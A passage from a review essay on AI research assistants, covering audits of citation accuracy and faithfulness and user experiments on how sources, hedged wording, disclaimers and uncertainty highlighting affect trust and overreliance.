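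Hirsch and colleagues separate hallucinations, which the agent's material does not support, from three kinds of citation mistake: relying on material that had no citation, leaving out the citation, and citing only some of the sources needed. The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports, and only about 31% of those were hallucinations. In the rest, the agent had the information, but the citation was missing or incomplete. Telling the orchestrator to avoid uncited material and giving it original snippets instead of notes raised citation recall by about five percentage points. Designers of source displays could likewise show the original passage instead of a summary.

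### Evidence that the answer leaves out

An answer can score perfectly on precision and recall even if it omits every paper that disagrees with it. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues tested for this with 168 debate questions, many worded to favour one side, such as why alternative energy cannot effectively replace fossil fuels. They called an answer one-sided if it had no statements for the position or none against it. Among the deep-research products, the share of one-sided answers ranged from 54.7% for GPT-5 to 94.8% for Microsoft's Copilot.

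An answer can pass this measure with a single opposing sentence, however much evidence it omits, and can fail for being one-sided even when the scientific question deserves a one-sided answer. To measure omissions properly, an auditor would need to know what a good answer should include, which takes an expert or a thorough independent search. The sources shown on the screen are not enough to determine this, although one experimental interface, PaperTrail, displays claims from the retrieved papers that an answer left out.

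*OpenScholar* comes closer to such a test by comparing AI answers with 108 answers written by experts. Other experts preferred its GPT-4o version to the human answer 70% of the time, but preferred GPT-4o without retrieval only 31% of the time. Retrieval helped, partly by improving coverage. However, the experts judged whole answers, and may have preferred a fuller answer without checking every citation.

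### How far to trust the graders

Audits of similar systems can give very different results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites two further examples. On DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks, citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%. On DRACO, which uses tasks from the AI search company Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

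| Audit | Systems | Share of citations that held up |
|---|---|---|
| Seo and colleagues | Ten models with web search | 55–88% |
| Onweller and colleagues | 11 commercial models writing reports | 39–77% |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Five deep-research products | 50–79% |
| DeepResearch Bench | Deep-research and search systems | 78–94% |

Much of the spread in results probably comes from differences in the questions and grading rules. For example, a comparison may need one figure from each of two papers. A grader who checks one source at a time, as in the audits by Onweller and colleagues and by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, may reject both citations even though the papers together support the claim. Some figures are also uncertain. For example, *DeepTRACE* lists the citation accuracy of Google's Gemini as 50.3% in its results table but 40.3% in its text.

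The graders make mistakes. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Seo and colleagues' AI grader agreed well with people, with kappas between 0.79 and 0.88 across its tasks. Hirsch and colleagues had a harder job, sorting sentences into six categories. Their method matched the human label for 76% of 50 sentences (a kappa of 0.62), while two people working separately reached a kappa of 0.71. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues report a correlation of 0.62 between their grader and human labels on 100 judgments. If half of the statements were supported, that would mean the labels agreed on about 81% of them.

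Errors like these can distort the results considerably. Suppose a grader correctly recognises 90% of supported claims and 90% of unsupported ones. A system whose citations are all sound would score 90%, and one with 80% sound citations would score 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. Good systems would look worse than they are. Comparisons between systems are more reliable than the absolute scores if the grader makes the same kinds of mistake with each.

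These studies don't show that automatic graders agree with scientists. Hirsch and colleagues' check used graduate students who were used to reading academic literature, and Narayanan Venkit and colleagues used professional annotators and computer science students. Seo and colleagues recruited subject specialists, but had them rate which types of source suit which subjects rather than check individual citations. A careful general reader can tell whether a paper contains the number 1.2, but needs more knowledge to tell whether two papers measured bias in the same way. Automatic graders may well be weakest on claims of the second kind.

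### Did the source shape the answer?

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* calls a citation faithful only if the source both supports the statement and influenced it. For example, a model might answer from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cite a document that says so. That citation would be correct but not faithful. If the model instead cited a document about Berlin's nightlife just because the city's name appears there, the citation would be neither correct nor faithful.

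Auditors cannot tell from an answer alone whether the model used the sources it cites, so researchers alter the documents and check how the model cites them. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, researchers copied fragments of Command R+'s answers into passages that did not support those answers. The model then cited the altered passages in up to 57% of cases.

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on a smaller model. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. They added four words of this answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon, although the article was still available. The model switched its citation to the altered text in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, but in only 2.9% on a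 set based on other web text. Three versions of the model that were trained further to find correct answers did no better.

Khan and Bhuyan also ran a control without the planted words, which exposed a flaw in one form of the test. When they planted words in passages that the answer already cited for something else, the model cited those passages 79% to 90% of the time, but it cited them every time without the planted words. The high rates are therefore not evidence that the words attracted the citations. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that even the better-controlled results could have another explanation, since a model that cites a passage containing the planted words may simply be following the instruction to answer from the documents. The test shows that matching words can attract a citation, but it doesn't measure how many ordinary citations are unfaithful.

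To find out what happens inside a model, van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, as it answered simple factual questions. They ran each question twice. For the capital of Uganda, the model received a document naming Kampala in one run and an irrelevant sentence of similar structure in the other. They then used activation patching, which means copying the model's internal values at one point from one run into the other. If the copied values matter for citing, the model's preference for opening a citation bracket over ending the sentence should change. They scored the change as

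Score = (patched preference − preference with the irrelevant document) ÷ (preference with the relevant document − preference with the irrelevant document)

A score of 0 means that the copied values made no difference, and 1 means that they fully restored the tendency to cite.

Copying the values at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break citing, even though the question was identical in both runs. The model seems to mark the name as one that also appears in the document, and to rely heavily on this match when it cites. If it cited because it had taken the answer from the document, the values at the answer itself should have been decisive, but they were not among the strongest influences. Van Dort and Heuss also restored more than 90% of missing citations by strengthening the relevant parts of the model by 20%, and removed 9 of 13 unwarranted ones by weakening a smaller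 set of parts.

This is good evidence that a model can cite on superficial grounds, but it does not prove that the citations were unfaithful. Van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produced its answers, so the document may have shaped the answer by another route. They also studied only one small model, mostly with one document at a time. If larger assistants work similarly, one might cite a passage about the right redshift model for a number that the passage does not contain. Audits find many errors of this kind, though nobody has shown that name matching causes them.

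### What a support rate says about the answer

Designers can use an audit to judge whether a source display deserves trust, but they need experiments to learn whether users will open the sources, notice invalid citations or reject an answer because of them.

A support rate is also a poor measure of how many answers are right. In an example from Seo and colleagues, all ten models reached the same conclusion on a medical question about vitamin A in fish oil. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health and reported it accurately. Perplexity's and Google's models cited marketing blogs, and 80% to 100% of their citations misreported the source. A user who rejected the badly cited answers would have rejected the same conclusion that the well-cited answers gave.

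As in the Bayes example, the value of reading a source depends on how much more often sources support right answers than wrong ones, which a single overall support rate doesn't show. Suppose an assistant is right 80% of the time and an audit finds that sources support 70% of its answers. The sources might support right and wrong answers equally often, in which case support would be no evidence that an answer is right. But the overall rate would also be 70% if sources supported 87.5% of right answers and no wrong ones, and then every supported answer would be right.

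## Experiments on showing sources

People tend to trust an AI's answer more when it comes with sources, even if some of the links are broken or lead to irrelevant pages. But in an experiment that recorded which answers people accepted, showing sources led them to accept fewer wrong ones. Both results can be true because the experiments measured different outcomes, used sources of different quality and gave people different reasons to open them. The participants were members of the public, and most had little at stake.

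### How much sources raise trust

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 US adults nine answers from Google's AI search, on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was on seven-point scales, and Li and Aral averaged these ratings into a trust score. Everyone saw the same wording, but one group of 814 people saw only the plain text, and another 785 also saw clickable links to sources.

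Trust was 0.09 points higher with links, and willingness to share the answer with a friend was 0.12 points higher. These effects are small, and they are less certain than the main analysis suggests, because it treats one person's nine ratings as if they came from nine people. Li and Aral also ran a more suitable test, randomly reshuffling people among the groups 500 times. About 3% of the reshuffles produced a trust difference this large, so the effect on trust is probably real.

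To test whether the links had to be good, Li and Aral made a second version of seven of the nine answers, in which one link was broken (five answers) or led to an irrelevant page (two answers). Each person in the group with links saw some original answers and some altered ones. A bad link lowered trust by only 0.02 points (margin of error about ±0.03), so one bad link did not cancel the benefit of having links. But Li and Aral left the answer's other links unchanged, and people might react differently if every link were bad.

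The remaining two answers were already faulty when Li and Aral collected them. When asked how governments can fight inflation, Google's AI suggested raising spending and cutting taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article called *7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation*. Inflation was one of only three topics on which links reliably raised trust, and in this case the extra trust was misplaced. Readers could have spotted the mistake from the cited article's title.

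Even random citations can raise trust. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each put ten questions of their own to ChatGPT, which answered in up to three sentences. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations, and participants rated their trust in it from 1 to 10. Some participants got relevant citations, while others got random links left over from earlier participants' questions. Trust was higher with citations, but five did no better than one, and random citations raised trust less than relevant ones did. The effect was small, with the number of citations accounting for only about 0.7% of the variation in ratings.

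Even the relevant citations in this experiment had no citation faithfulness, because they came from a Google search run after ChatGPT had answered and so could not have influenced the answer. People still trusted the answers more when these citations were shown.

The closest later test suggests that the boost affects only first impressions. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 US adults one chatbot conversation about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The chatbot's answer was right or wrong, and came with source icons, an indication of the chatbot's confidence, both or neither. These indicators slightly changed people's impressions of the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of medical answers regardless of the indicators. Scientists may never learn whether a particular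 answer was right, so their first impression could last.

### Other cues that change trust

Li and Aral tested several other features in the same experiment, with around 800 people in each group. The table shows the differences in points on the seven-point scales.

| Feature | Compared with | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links to sources | Plain answer | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| Uncertainty highlighting | Plain answer | −0.16 | −0.18 |
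| Only uncertain claims highlighted | Certain and uncertain claims highlighted | −0.34 | −0.49 |
| Low approval from other users | High approval | −0.21 | −0.29 |
| Description of how AI search works | Plain answer | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Same text, labelled as ordinary search | Plain answer | +0.04 | +0.14 |

Li and Aral highlighted in green the statements that had valid references, and in orange those for which they found conflicting evidence online. Some answers showed both colours and others only orange. They conclude that both versions reduced trust. But if the two versions appeared about equally often, the figures in the table imply that nearly all of the drop came from the orange-only answers. Some of that drop was probably justified, since orange marked disputed claims. The experiment did not test whether highlighting improved anyone's judgment, because participants never had to decide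 which claims were right.

The approval ratings were invented. Under each answer was the percentage of users who had supposedly found information on the topic helpful, which was a random number between 65 and 95 for high approval or between 5 and 35 for low approval. Because the numbers were random, any change in trust they caused was unwarranted. The gap in trust between high and low approval was more than twice the effect of adding links.

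The description of AI search, which Li and Aral adapted from Google's account of its strengths and limitations, made no detectable difference. There is also no good evidence that people trust AI search less than ordinary search. Trust was slightly higher when the same text appeared as an ordinary search result, but a difference that large arose in 27% of the random reshuffles. The difference in willingness to share was more reliable.

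### What sources do to reliance

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured which answers 308 US adults would accept, something trust ratings do not show. Each person answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of people in a pilot study had answered correctly.

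Each question came with an answer from "Theta", a fictional AI system that was right half the time. The answer could include a paragraph of explanation, three links, both or neither. Every participant saw each combination once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web, and they did not find out which answers were right until the end, if at all.

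| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Final accuracy (AI right 50% of the time) | Final accuracy if AI were right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 58.1% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 66.0% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 65.1% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 68.5% |

Sources on their own reduced overreliance by ten percentage points. People also accepted more of the right answers, although that increase could be due to chance. Most importantly, sources affected right and wrong answers differently, a statistically reliable difference (p = 0.002). Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong.

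Even with sources, people accepted right answers only slightly more often than wrong ones. When they saw only the answer, they accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the questions had surprising answers.

Research assistants normally explain their answers, so the most relevant comparison is between explanations with and without sources. Adding sources reduced the share of wrong answers that participants accepted from 83% to 77% and hardly changed the share of right answers they accepted. Sources helped more when there was no explanation, possibly because a fluent explanation makes the links seem less necessary.

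The last column shows what would happen if the AI were more accurate but people still accepted right and wrong answers at the rates observed. Showing sources without an explanation gives the best results only if the AI is right less than about 57% of the time. Above that, showing both is better. But accepting every answer would give 80%, well above any figure in the column. People might well behave differently with a better AI, and scientists working in their own field should be better at spotting errors than people facing questions chosen to be difficult.

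### Explanations that contradict themselves

Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, so a reader could catch the error without opening a link. One put the share of South Americans who live in Brazil at more than two thirds, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes the share roughly half. Another described the platypus as the only mammal that does not give birth to live young, but also mentioned the echidna, which lays eggs too.

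People accepted 70% of the wrong answers when the explanations were contradictory and 83% when they were consistent. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions. This seems promising for research assistants, which could warn an astronomer that a number in the summary differs from one further down.

The evidence for it is limited, though. The contradictions arose naturally in answers to three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways that affected reliance. No explanation for a right answer contained a contradiction, so the experiment does not show whether one would lead people to reject a right answer. Even when the contradiction appeared within a single paragraph, people still accepted most of the wrong answers.

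### Who opens the sources, and what happens to their trust

Most participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment (189 of 308) never opened a source link, while 45 opened at least one on each of the four questions that had links. Overall, participants opened a source for 26% of the answers that offered any.

When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who left the links unopened and 19.5% for those who had no links. Those who opened a source still accepted 63% of the wrong answers, even though the sources were real, relevant and generally accurate. They may also have been more careful to begin with, which would exaggerate the benefit of opening a source.

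Ding and colleagues found even less checking. They counted a check whenever someone moved the mouse over a citation, which revealed its web address. People did this for only 193 of 1,976 answers (about 10%), and they trusted those answers less.

In their abstract, Ding and colleagues describe this as a decrease in trust when participants checked, but participants chose whether to check. People who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to look. Their own theory predicts this, because they follow the philosopher Annette Baier in treating trust as a willingness to leave someone unmonitored, which makes checking a sign of distrust.

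When people checked random citations, they rated the answers 7.55 on average, close to the 7.73 for answers without citations. Seeing an irrelevant web address may have removed the boost from the citation, or the people who checked may have been doubtful from the start. The data are not enough to determine which explanation is right. People could also rarely have known from a web address alone that the answer was wrong.

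Kim and colleagues' results suggest both that doubt leads people to open sources and that reading the sources lowers their opinion of wrong answers. People opened sources about equally often for right and wrong answers (27% and 25%), so any doubts they had beforehand were not concentrated on the wrong ones. Yet on a seven-point scale for how well the answer was justified, those who opened a source rated right answers 0.25 points lower than those who did not, and wrong answers 0.79 points lower. If earlier doubt fully explained the lower ratings, the two gaps should be similar. The larger gap for wrong answers suggests that reading the sources lowered people's opinion of those answers, while the smaller gap for right answers may well reflect doubts people had before they clicked. A firmer conclusion would require randomly assigning people to open the sources.

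### Telling people which answer has better support

Designers could also do some of the checking for the user. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, tested a version of this with 21 online workers and 30 questions. The workers saw two answers to the same question and said which they trusted more. One answer drew on relevant passages that covered the question well. The other drew on passages that covered only part of it, or came from the model's training alone. The workers then saw the same pair with extra information and chose again.

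The extra information took one of three forms:

- Source attribution listed the passages behind an answer, or stated that it had no traceable origin.
- Factual grounding linked each statement to its source, or warned that readers could not reliably check the claims.
- Information coverage said whether the answer dealt with several aspects of the topic, and named something that the weaker answer might have missed.

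The workers preferred the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons before seeing this information and in 165 afterwards. They switched from the weaker answer to the better one in 27 of 100 comparisons with factual grounding, 23 with source attribution and 19 with information coverage. The ranking of the three forms means little, because each was shown with a different set of questions.

The overall improvement is large, but the test was easy. The information was always true, and it came close to telling people which answer was worse just before they chose again. The result shows that people will use a plain statement about an answer's support, which is much easier than judging the support themselves. Six of the workers supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons, so the sample was also narrower than the total suggests. The workers only said which answer they trusted more, and the weaker answer was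 not necessarily wrong.

The workers' comments help explain why so many preferred the weaker answer at first. They liked answers that were clear, gave specific examples or offered practical advice. Several said that sources did not matter for subjective questions, such as which Marvel film is best. For factual questions, sources often determined which answer workers preferred. Astronomers mostly ask research assistants factual questions, so they might pay more attention to sources than these averages suggest.

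Information coverage is the only one of the three that addresses omissions. But Łajewska and Balog could name a missing topic because they had deliberately left something out of the weaker answers. Warning users about a paper the research assistant never retrieved would be much harder.

### Why sources can raise trust and reduce overreliance

Kim and colleagues found both effects in their experiment. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding sources raised people's rating of its justification from 2.8 to 3.9 out of 7 and their confidence in their own final answers from 4.9 to 5.4. Yet they accepted fewer of these wrong answers, 68% instead of 78%. From the ratings alone, a researcher would have concluded that sources were misleading people.

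People's trust can also change without a change in their behaviour. In *PaperTrail* (2026), an interface that matched claims to evidence lowered people's trust but did not detectably change their reliance. Li and Aral, and Ding and colleagues, found effects on trust, but these are therefore weak evidence about whether people would have accepted more wrong answers.

In both experiments, people trusted answers more when they came with sources, with little regard to the quality of those sources. Apart from cases like the inflation answer, neither experiment shows that sources made people trust something false, so it is unclear how much of the extra trust was mistaken. Li and Aral changed the links without changing the answers, and an answer with a broken link can still be right. Ding and colleagues did not score ChatGPT's answers for accuracy.

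The quality of the sources matters more for behaviour. A reader who opens a relevant and accurate source can discover that the answer is wrong, which a broken or random link doesn't allow. Kim and colleagues therefore show what good sources can do, and they warn that bad ones might even increase overreliance. Real assistants often don't provide such good sources. Seo and colleagues found that differences between providers accounted for 88% to 96% of the variation in citation quality, so the same source display could be helpful in one company's product and useless in another's.

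Finally, people need a reason to open a source and time to read it. Li and Aral's participants received a fixed payment of $2.40 for giving their opinion of each answer, and nothing in the task depended on what the links said. Participants who saw links stayed on the page about six seconds longer on average, which is not enough time to read much. Kim and colleagues' participants had to answer a question that most of them could not answer alone, and opening a link could give them the answer. They were also paid a fixed amount, which may be why most of them never clicked a link.

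Checking was much more common in a smaller study that Kim and colleagues ran first. Sixteen people thought aloud while using ChatGPT to answer questions during a video call of about an hour.

| Study | What people had to do | Answers with sources that people checked |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Rate answers to their own questions | 10% (moved the mouse over a citation) |
| Kim and colleagues, online experiment | Answer difficult questions | 26% (opened a source) |
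| Kim and colleagues, video calls | Answer questions while thinking aloud | 64% (checked a source) |

One participant on a video call had to work out how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled with each square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size. The participant first accepted its answer, then checked the sources, noticed the error and corrected it. However, participants on the calls ended up agreeing with a wrong answer in 4 of the 30 cases where they had checked sources. They also knew a researcher was watching, which probably made them more diligent than usual.

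People's accounts of their own habits fit this pattern. In a survey of 1,000 US chatbot users by Warren and colleagues, 39% said they double-check answers when the subject is important or the stakes are high. One interviewee would click on a source, but probably not when in a rush. Another felt a link made it seem as if the AI "actually went in and did research", so for some people a source may replace the checking it is meant to encourage.

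I think the most likely explanation is that showing a source makes almost everyone think better of an answer, but it helps people catch errors only if the source is good, and mainly if they open it. An astronomer about to put a number in a paper has far more reason to open the source than someone rating answers for a fixed fee. If she doesn't open it, her expertise may not protect her. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) raises the same concern about doctors who are given wrong advice with citations that only appear to support it.

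That study also proposes a good test of this explanation. Researchers would pair right and wrong answers with sources that support them, match only the topic, or contradict them, or with no sources, and record which answers people accept. If the explanation is correct, sources that match only the topic would raise trust almost as much as supporting ones, and people who did not open them would accept at least as many wrong answers as people who saw no sources.

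## Experiments on how answers are worded

Most people in the experiments on sources never opened a link, so even a good source often could not help them find an error. Readers are less likely to skip the wording of the answer itself. An assistant can express doubt in words, mark the passages most likely to be wrong, argue both for and against a conclusion, or let readers draw their own. Each of these has reduced overreliance in at least one experiment, but people usually also rejected more right answers or took longer. Whether the benefit outweighs these drawbacks depends mostly on whether the assistant casts doubt on the answers that are actually wrong.

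### Hedged wording

A hedge such as "I'm not sure, but" can make people doubt both the answer it introduces and the whole system, including answers that carry no hedge. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that found evidence of both effects. In September 2023, 404 people in the US answered eight yes-or-no medical questions online, using any resources they liked. One group had no AI. The others also saw AI answers attributed to a fictional search engine. Microsoft's Copilot had generated these answers that July, and they were right on four of the eight questions.

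Some people saw only plain answers. For others, a random half of the answers began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but..."). First-person hedges cut agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance (77.6% agreement and 67.9% accuracy). The AI was wrong half the time, so it is not surprising that people without it were the most accurate, at 74.2%. They also took less time, 1.6 minutes per question instead of about 2.1.

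Kim and colleagues also broke the results down by whether the AI was right and whether the particular answer carried a hedge.

| Group | Answer | Final accuracy when the AI was right | Final accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | No hedge | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person hedges | No hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person hedges | Hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal hedges | No hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
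| Impersonal hedges | Hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

The two wordings seem to have worked differently. People who sometimes saw first-person hedges caught more errors even in answers without one, so much of the benefit came from general wariness. People who saw impersonal hedges improved only on the answers that contained them. This breakdown was exploratory and its figures come from separate statistical models, but the questionnaire results are consistent with it. First-person hedges reduced people's willingness to use the system (2.9 out of 5, against 3.3 for plain answers), while impersonal ones did not. People who saw first-person hedges were also more likely to attribute the uncertainty to the AI's own limitations (21% against 7%). For a scientist deciding which answers to check, doubt limited to the hedged answers is probably more useful.

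Because half of the AI's answers were wrong, the experiment made hedging seem less harmful than it would be with a more accurate AI. If the AI were right 80% of the time and people reacted to impersonal hedges as they did here, their accuracy would be about 82% with no hedges, 76% with a hedge on every answer, and 85% with hedges on only the wrong answers. Randomly placed impersonal hedges would improve people's accuracy on the hedged answers if the AI were right less than about 57% of the time. For first-person hedges, the limit is about 74%.

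### Do hedges send people to the sources?

A hedge could also work indirectly, by giving people a reason to check the answer. In the first-person group, people reported running their own web search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. They did not click on the assistant's links more often when an answer was hedged, though, so the hedges may have led them to use a search engine instead of the cited source.

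A small pilot presented at a workshop in November 2025 found that hedging had a much stronger effect on whether people opened citations. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park gave six people quiz questions with answers from a customised ChatGPT. Half of the answers began with "I'm not sure", and half cited an unrelated page instead of a supporting one. Participants opened the source for 70% of the hedged answers and 30% of the others. After opening it, they accepted 58% of the answers with supporting citations and 16% of those with unrelated ones.

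Across all answers, including those nobody checked, the hedge lowered acceptance from 60% to 50% with an unrelated citation and from 63% to 57% with a matching one. The difference between those drops is tiny for a sample of six. The figures also imply, oddly, that people accepted about 62% of the unchecked answers with matching citations and nearly all of those with unrelated citations, although someone who has not opened a source should have little way of telling the two apart. Half of the chatbot's answers were right, and Sohn and colleagues do not report acceptance separately for right and wrong answers, so some of the rejected answers may have been right. The pilot is a good reason to run a larger experiment, but it is weak evidence for anything more specific than the idea that wording can prompt people to open the source.

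### Why a hedge has to track error

The best and most recent test of this point is *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026). It used recordings of a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI tries to pick it from 24 similar ones. The person cannot see what the AI picked. 210 UK adults read these exchanges from the person's side and said whether they would accept each move. The AI had picked the right piece only 36% of the time.

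| What people saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Message and a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description, with hedges where the model was uncertain | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

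The hedges in both versions differed only in placement, not wording. In the third row, Poelitz and colleagues placed them using the answer key, which no real assistant would have. In the fourth, they asked the model, GPT-4.1, how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and added a hedge when its probabilities were widely spread. A real assistant could use this signal.

Compared with the description alone, these realistic hedges reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 7 percentage points and of right moves by 18. If the AI were right 80% of the time and people accepted moves at the same rates, the hedges would prevent people from accepting one or two wrong moves and about 15 right ones out of every 100. Hedges placed using the answer key would prevent them from accepting about four of each. The contrast is large, but it is based on stated intentions, since participants never interacted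 with the AI themselves.

The realistic hedges failed because, on the moves in this study, the model's confidence distinguished right from wrong no better than chance. Confidence was a somewhat better guide over a larger set of moves and with newer models. Across GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, hedging whenever uncertainty was above its median would flag 57% to 68% of wrong moves, but also 41% to 48% of right ones.

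Bayes' rule shows how little a reader would learn from such a hedge. Take an assistant that is right 80% of the time and hedges 62% of its wrong answers and 45% of its right ones:

P(right, given a hedge) = (0.8 × 0.45) ÷ (0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.62) ≈ 74%

P(right, given no hedge) = (0.8 × 0.55) ÷ (0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.38) ≈ 85%

The error rates are therefore 26% for hedged answers and 15% for unhedged ones. In the earlier example, a five-minute check was worthwhile above an error rate of about 12%. An astronomer in that position should check both kinds of answer, so the hedge would not change what she does.

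The signal was especially poor when there were several plausible candidates. The models became more uncertain when the instruction was vague, but hardly more when the board held several lookalike pieces, even though errors rose from 19% to 50%. A model often chose a wrong piece and stayed almost as confident, instead of spreading its confidence across the lookalikes. A research assistant could well do the same with two similar sky surveys, or with two papers on rival redshift models.

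Models also tend not to express doubt unprompted, so a confident tone is poor evidence that an answer is right. When given the puzzle as an image, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of turns, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. GPT-5 did ask about twice as often on turns where the AI in the original recording had picked the wrong piece. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites earlier research in which models favoured decisive answers over hedged ones, and a 2023 study in which their stated confidence averaged 94% regardless of the quality of their explanations.

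The result for the precise description may be the most useful one for designers. The description cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points, left acceptance of right moves almost unchanged, and did not require the model to estimate its own uncertainty. A research assistant could similarly state which survey, quantity and sample its answer refers to. An astronomer who had asked about a different survey would notice the mismatch at once. The description would not help her spot a wrong number from the right survey, because people in the puzzle caught errors by comparing the description with what they had asked for.

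### The same warning on every answer

A disclaimer that appears on every answer cannot show which answers are wrong, so it can help only by making people read more carefully. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared a disclaimer with two other designs, one that highlighted uncertain words and one that implied the answer without stating it. They recruited 400 online workers and used advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model at the time. Each participant tried two difficult questions from a law-school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants then saw advice, which was often wrong by design, and answered again.

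The table covers the law-school questions on which a person's first answer differed from the advice.

| Form of advice | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer with explanation | 66% | 56% |
| Disclaimer added | 71% | 44% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Answer implied but not stated | 58% | 37% |

The disclaimer told people to verify the information and adapt it to their problem. It was the only design that improved the balance between right and wrong switches by a statistically reliable amount (p = 0.04), and it added little or no time. This is a surprisingly good result for one fixed sentence, but Bo and colleagues tested three designs on two tasks, so one result at that level could easily be chance. The disclaimer did not improve the balance for the jars, and none of the designs reliably changed final accuracy on the law-school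 questions. Everyone also answered the same two questions. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that people may learn to ignore a warning they see every time, which seems likely for a scientist who uses an assistant daily.

On the law-school questions, people's confidence rose more after they had wrongly followed or wrongly ignored the advice than after they had made the right choice, so it did not help them catch these mistakes either.

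### Marking uncertain passages

Colouring doubtful passages should make checking quicker than hedging does, because readers can see where an error may be, not just that there may be one. Designers usually base the colours on the probability the model assigned to each token (a word or part of a word) when generating it.

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) reports the strongest result. In spring 2023, 120 online workers used a search tool built on GPT-3 to decide which of two SUVs had more cargo space for its length. For some people, the tool coloured measurements red if their probability was 50% or lower. For others, it also coloured the rest green. On the last of three tasks, the tool's first reply was likely to contain a wrong figure.

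On that task, 26% of people chose the right vehicle without colours, 53% with red marks alone and 58% with both colours. The colours worked mainly by making people ask again. Among those who had asked for a direct comparison, 15 of 31 people with colours made a useful follow-up query on the last task, while two of 19 without colours followed up on either of the last two. People with colours took somewhat longer on the last task and made 3.0 to 3.6 queries on average, compared with 2.2 for people without them. Accuracy on the easy tasks was similar in all groups, and people rated the tool about as reliable with colours as without.

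However, the conditions were close to ideal for the red marks. Spatharioti and colleagues had given the model the true measurements for every query except the first one on the last task, so the marks appeared mostly where the errors were, and anyone who asked again could get the right figure. A scientist who asks an assistant the same question again may get the same error, and has to open a paper to find out whether the answer is right.

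Bo and colleagues got much less encouraging results. They coloured any word in GPT-4o's advice pink if its probability was below about 61%, and red if it was below about 37%. As the table above shows, people followed wrong advice less often on the law-school questions, but they also seemed to follow right advice less often, although the second drop could be due to chance. They also took longer. Of the three designs, only this one made people rate the advice as less accurate and say it gave them less confidence.

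Much of the difference is probably due to what the colours marked. In the vehicle task, they marked the few numbers on which the decision depended. In an argument, a word can have a low probability just because another would do equally well. For example, a model may split the probability between "lower bias" and "smaller bias", which make the same claim. Research assistants might therefore do better to mark only numbers, names and similar details.

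Even then, the marks would miss errors to which the model assigns a high probability. In the puzzle study, GPT-4.1 gave the pieces it chose an average probability of 97%, but only 53% were right. A 50% threshold would have flagged very few errors. These probabilities are also often unavailable. Spatharioti and colleagues had to use GPT-3 because newer models did not provide them, and Poelitz and colleagues could not get them for GPT-5 or GPT-5.5.

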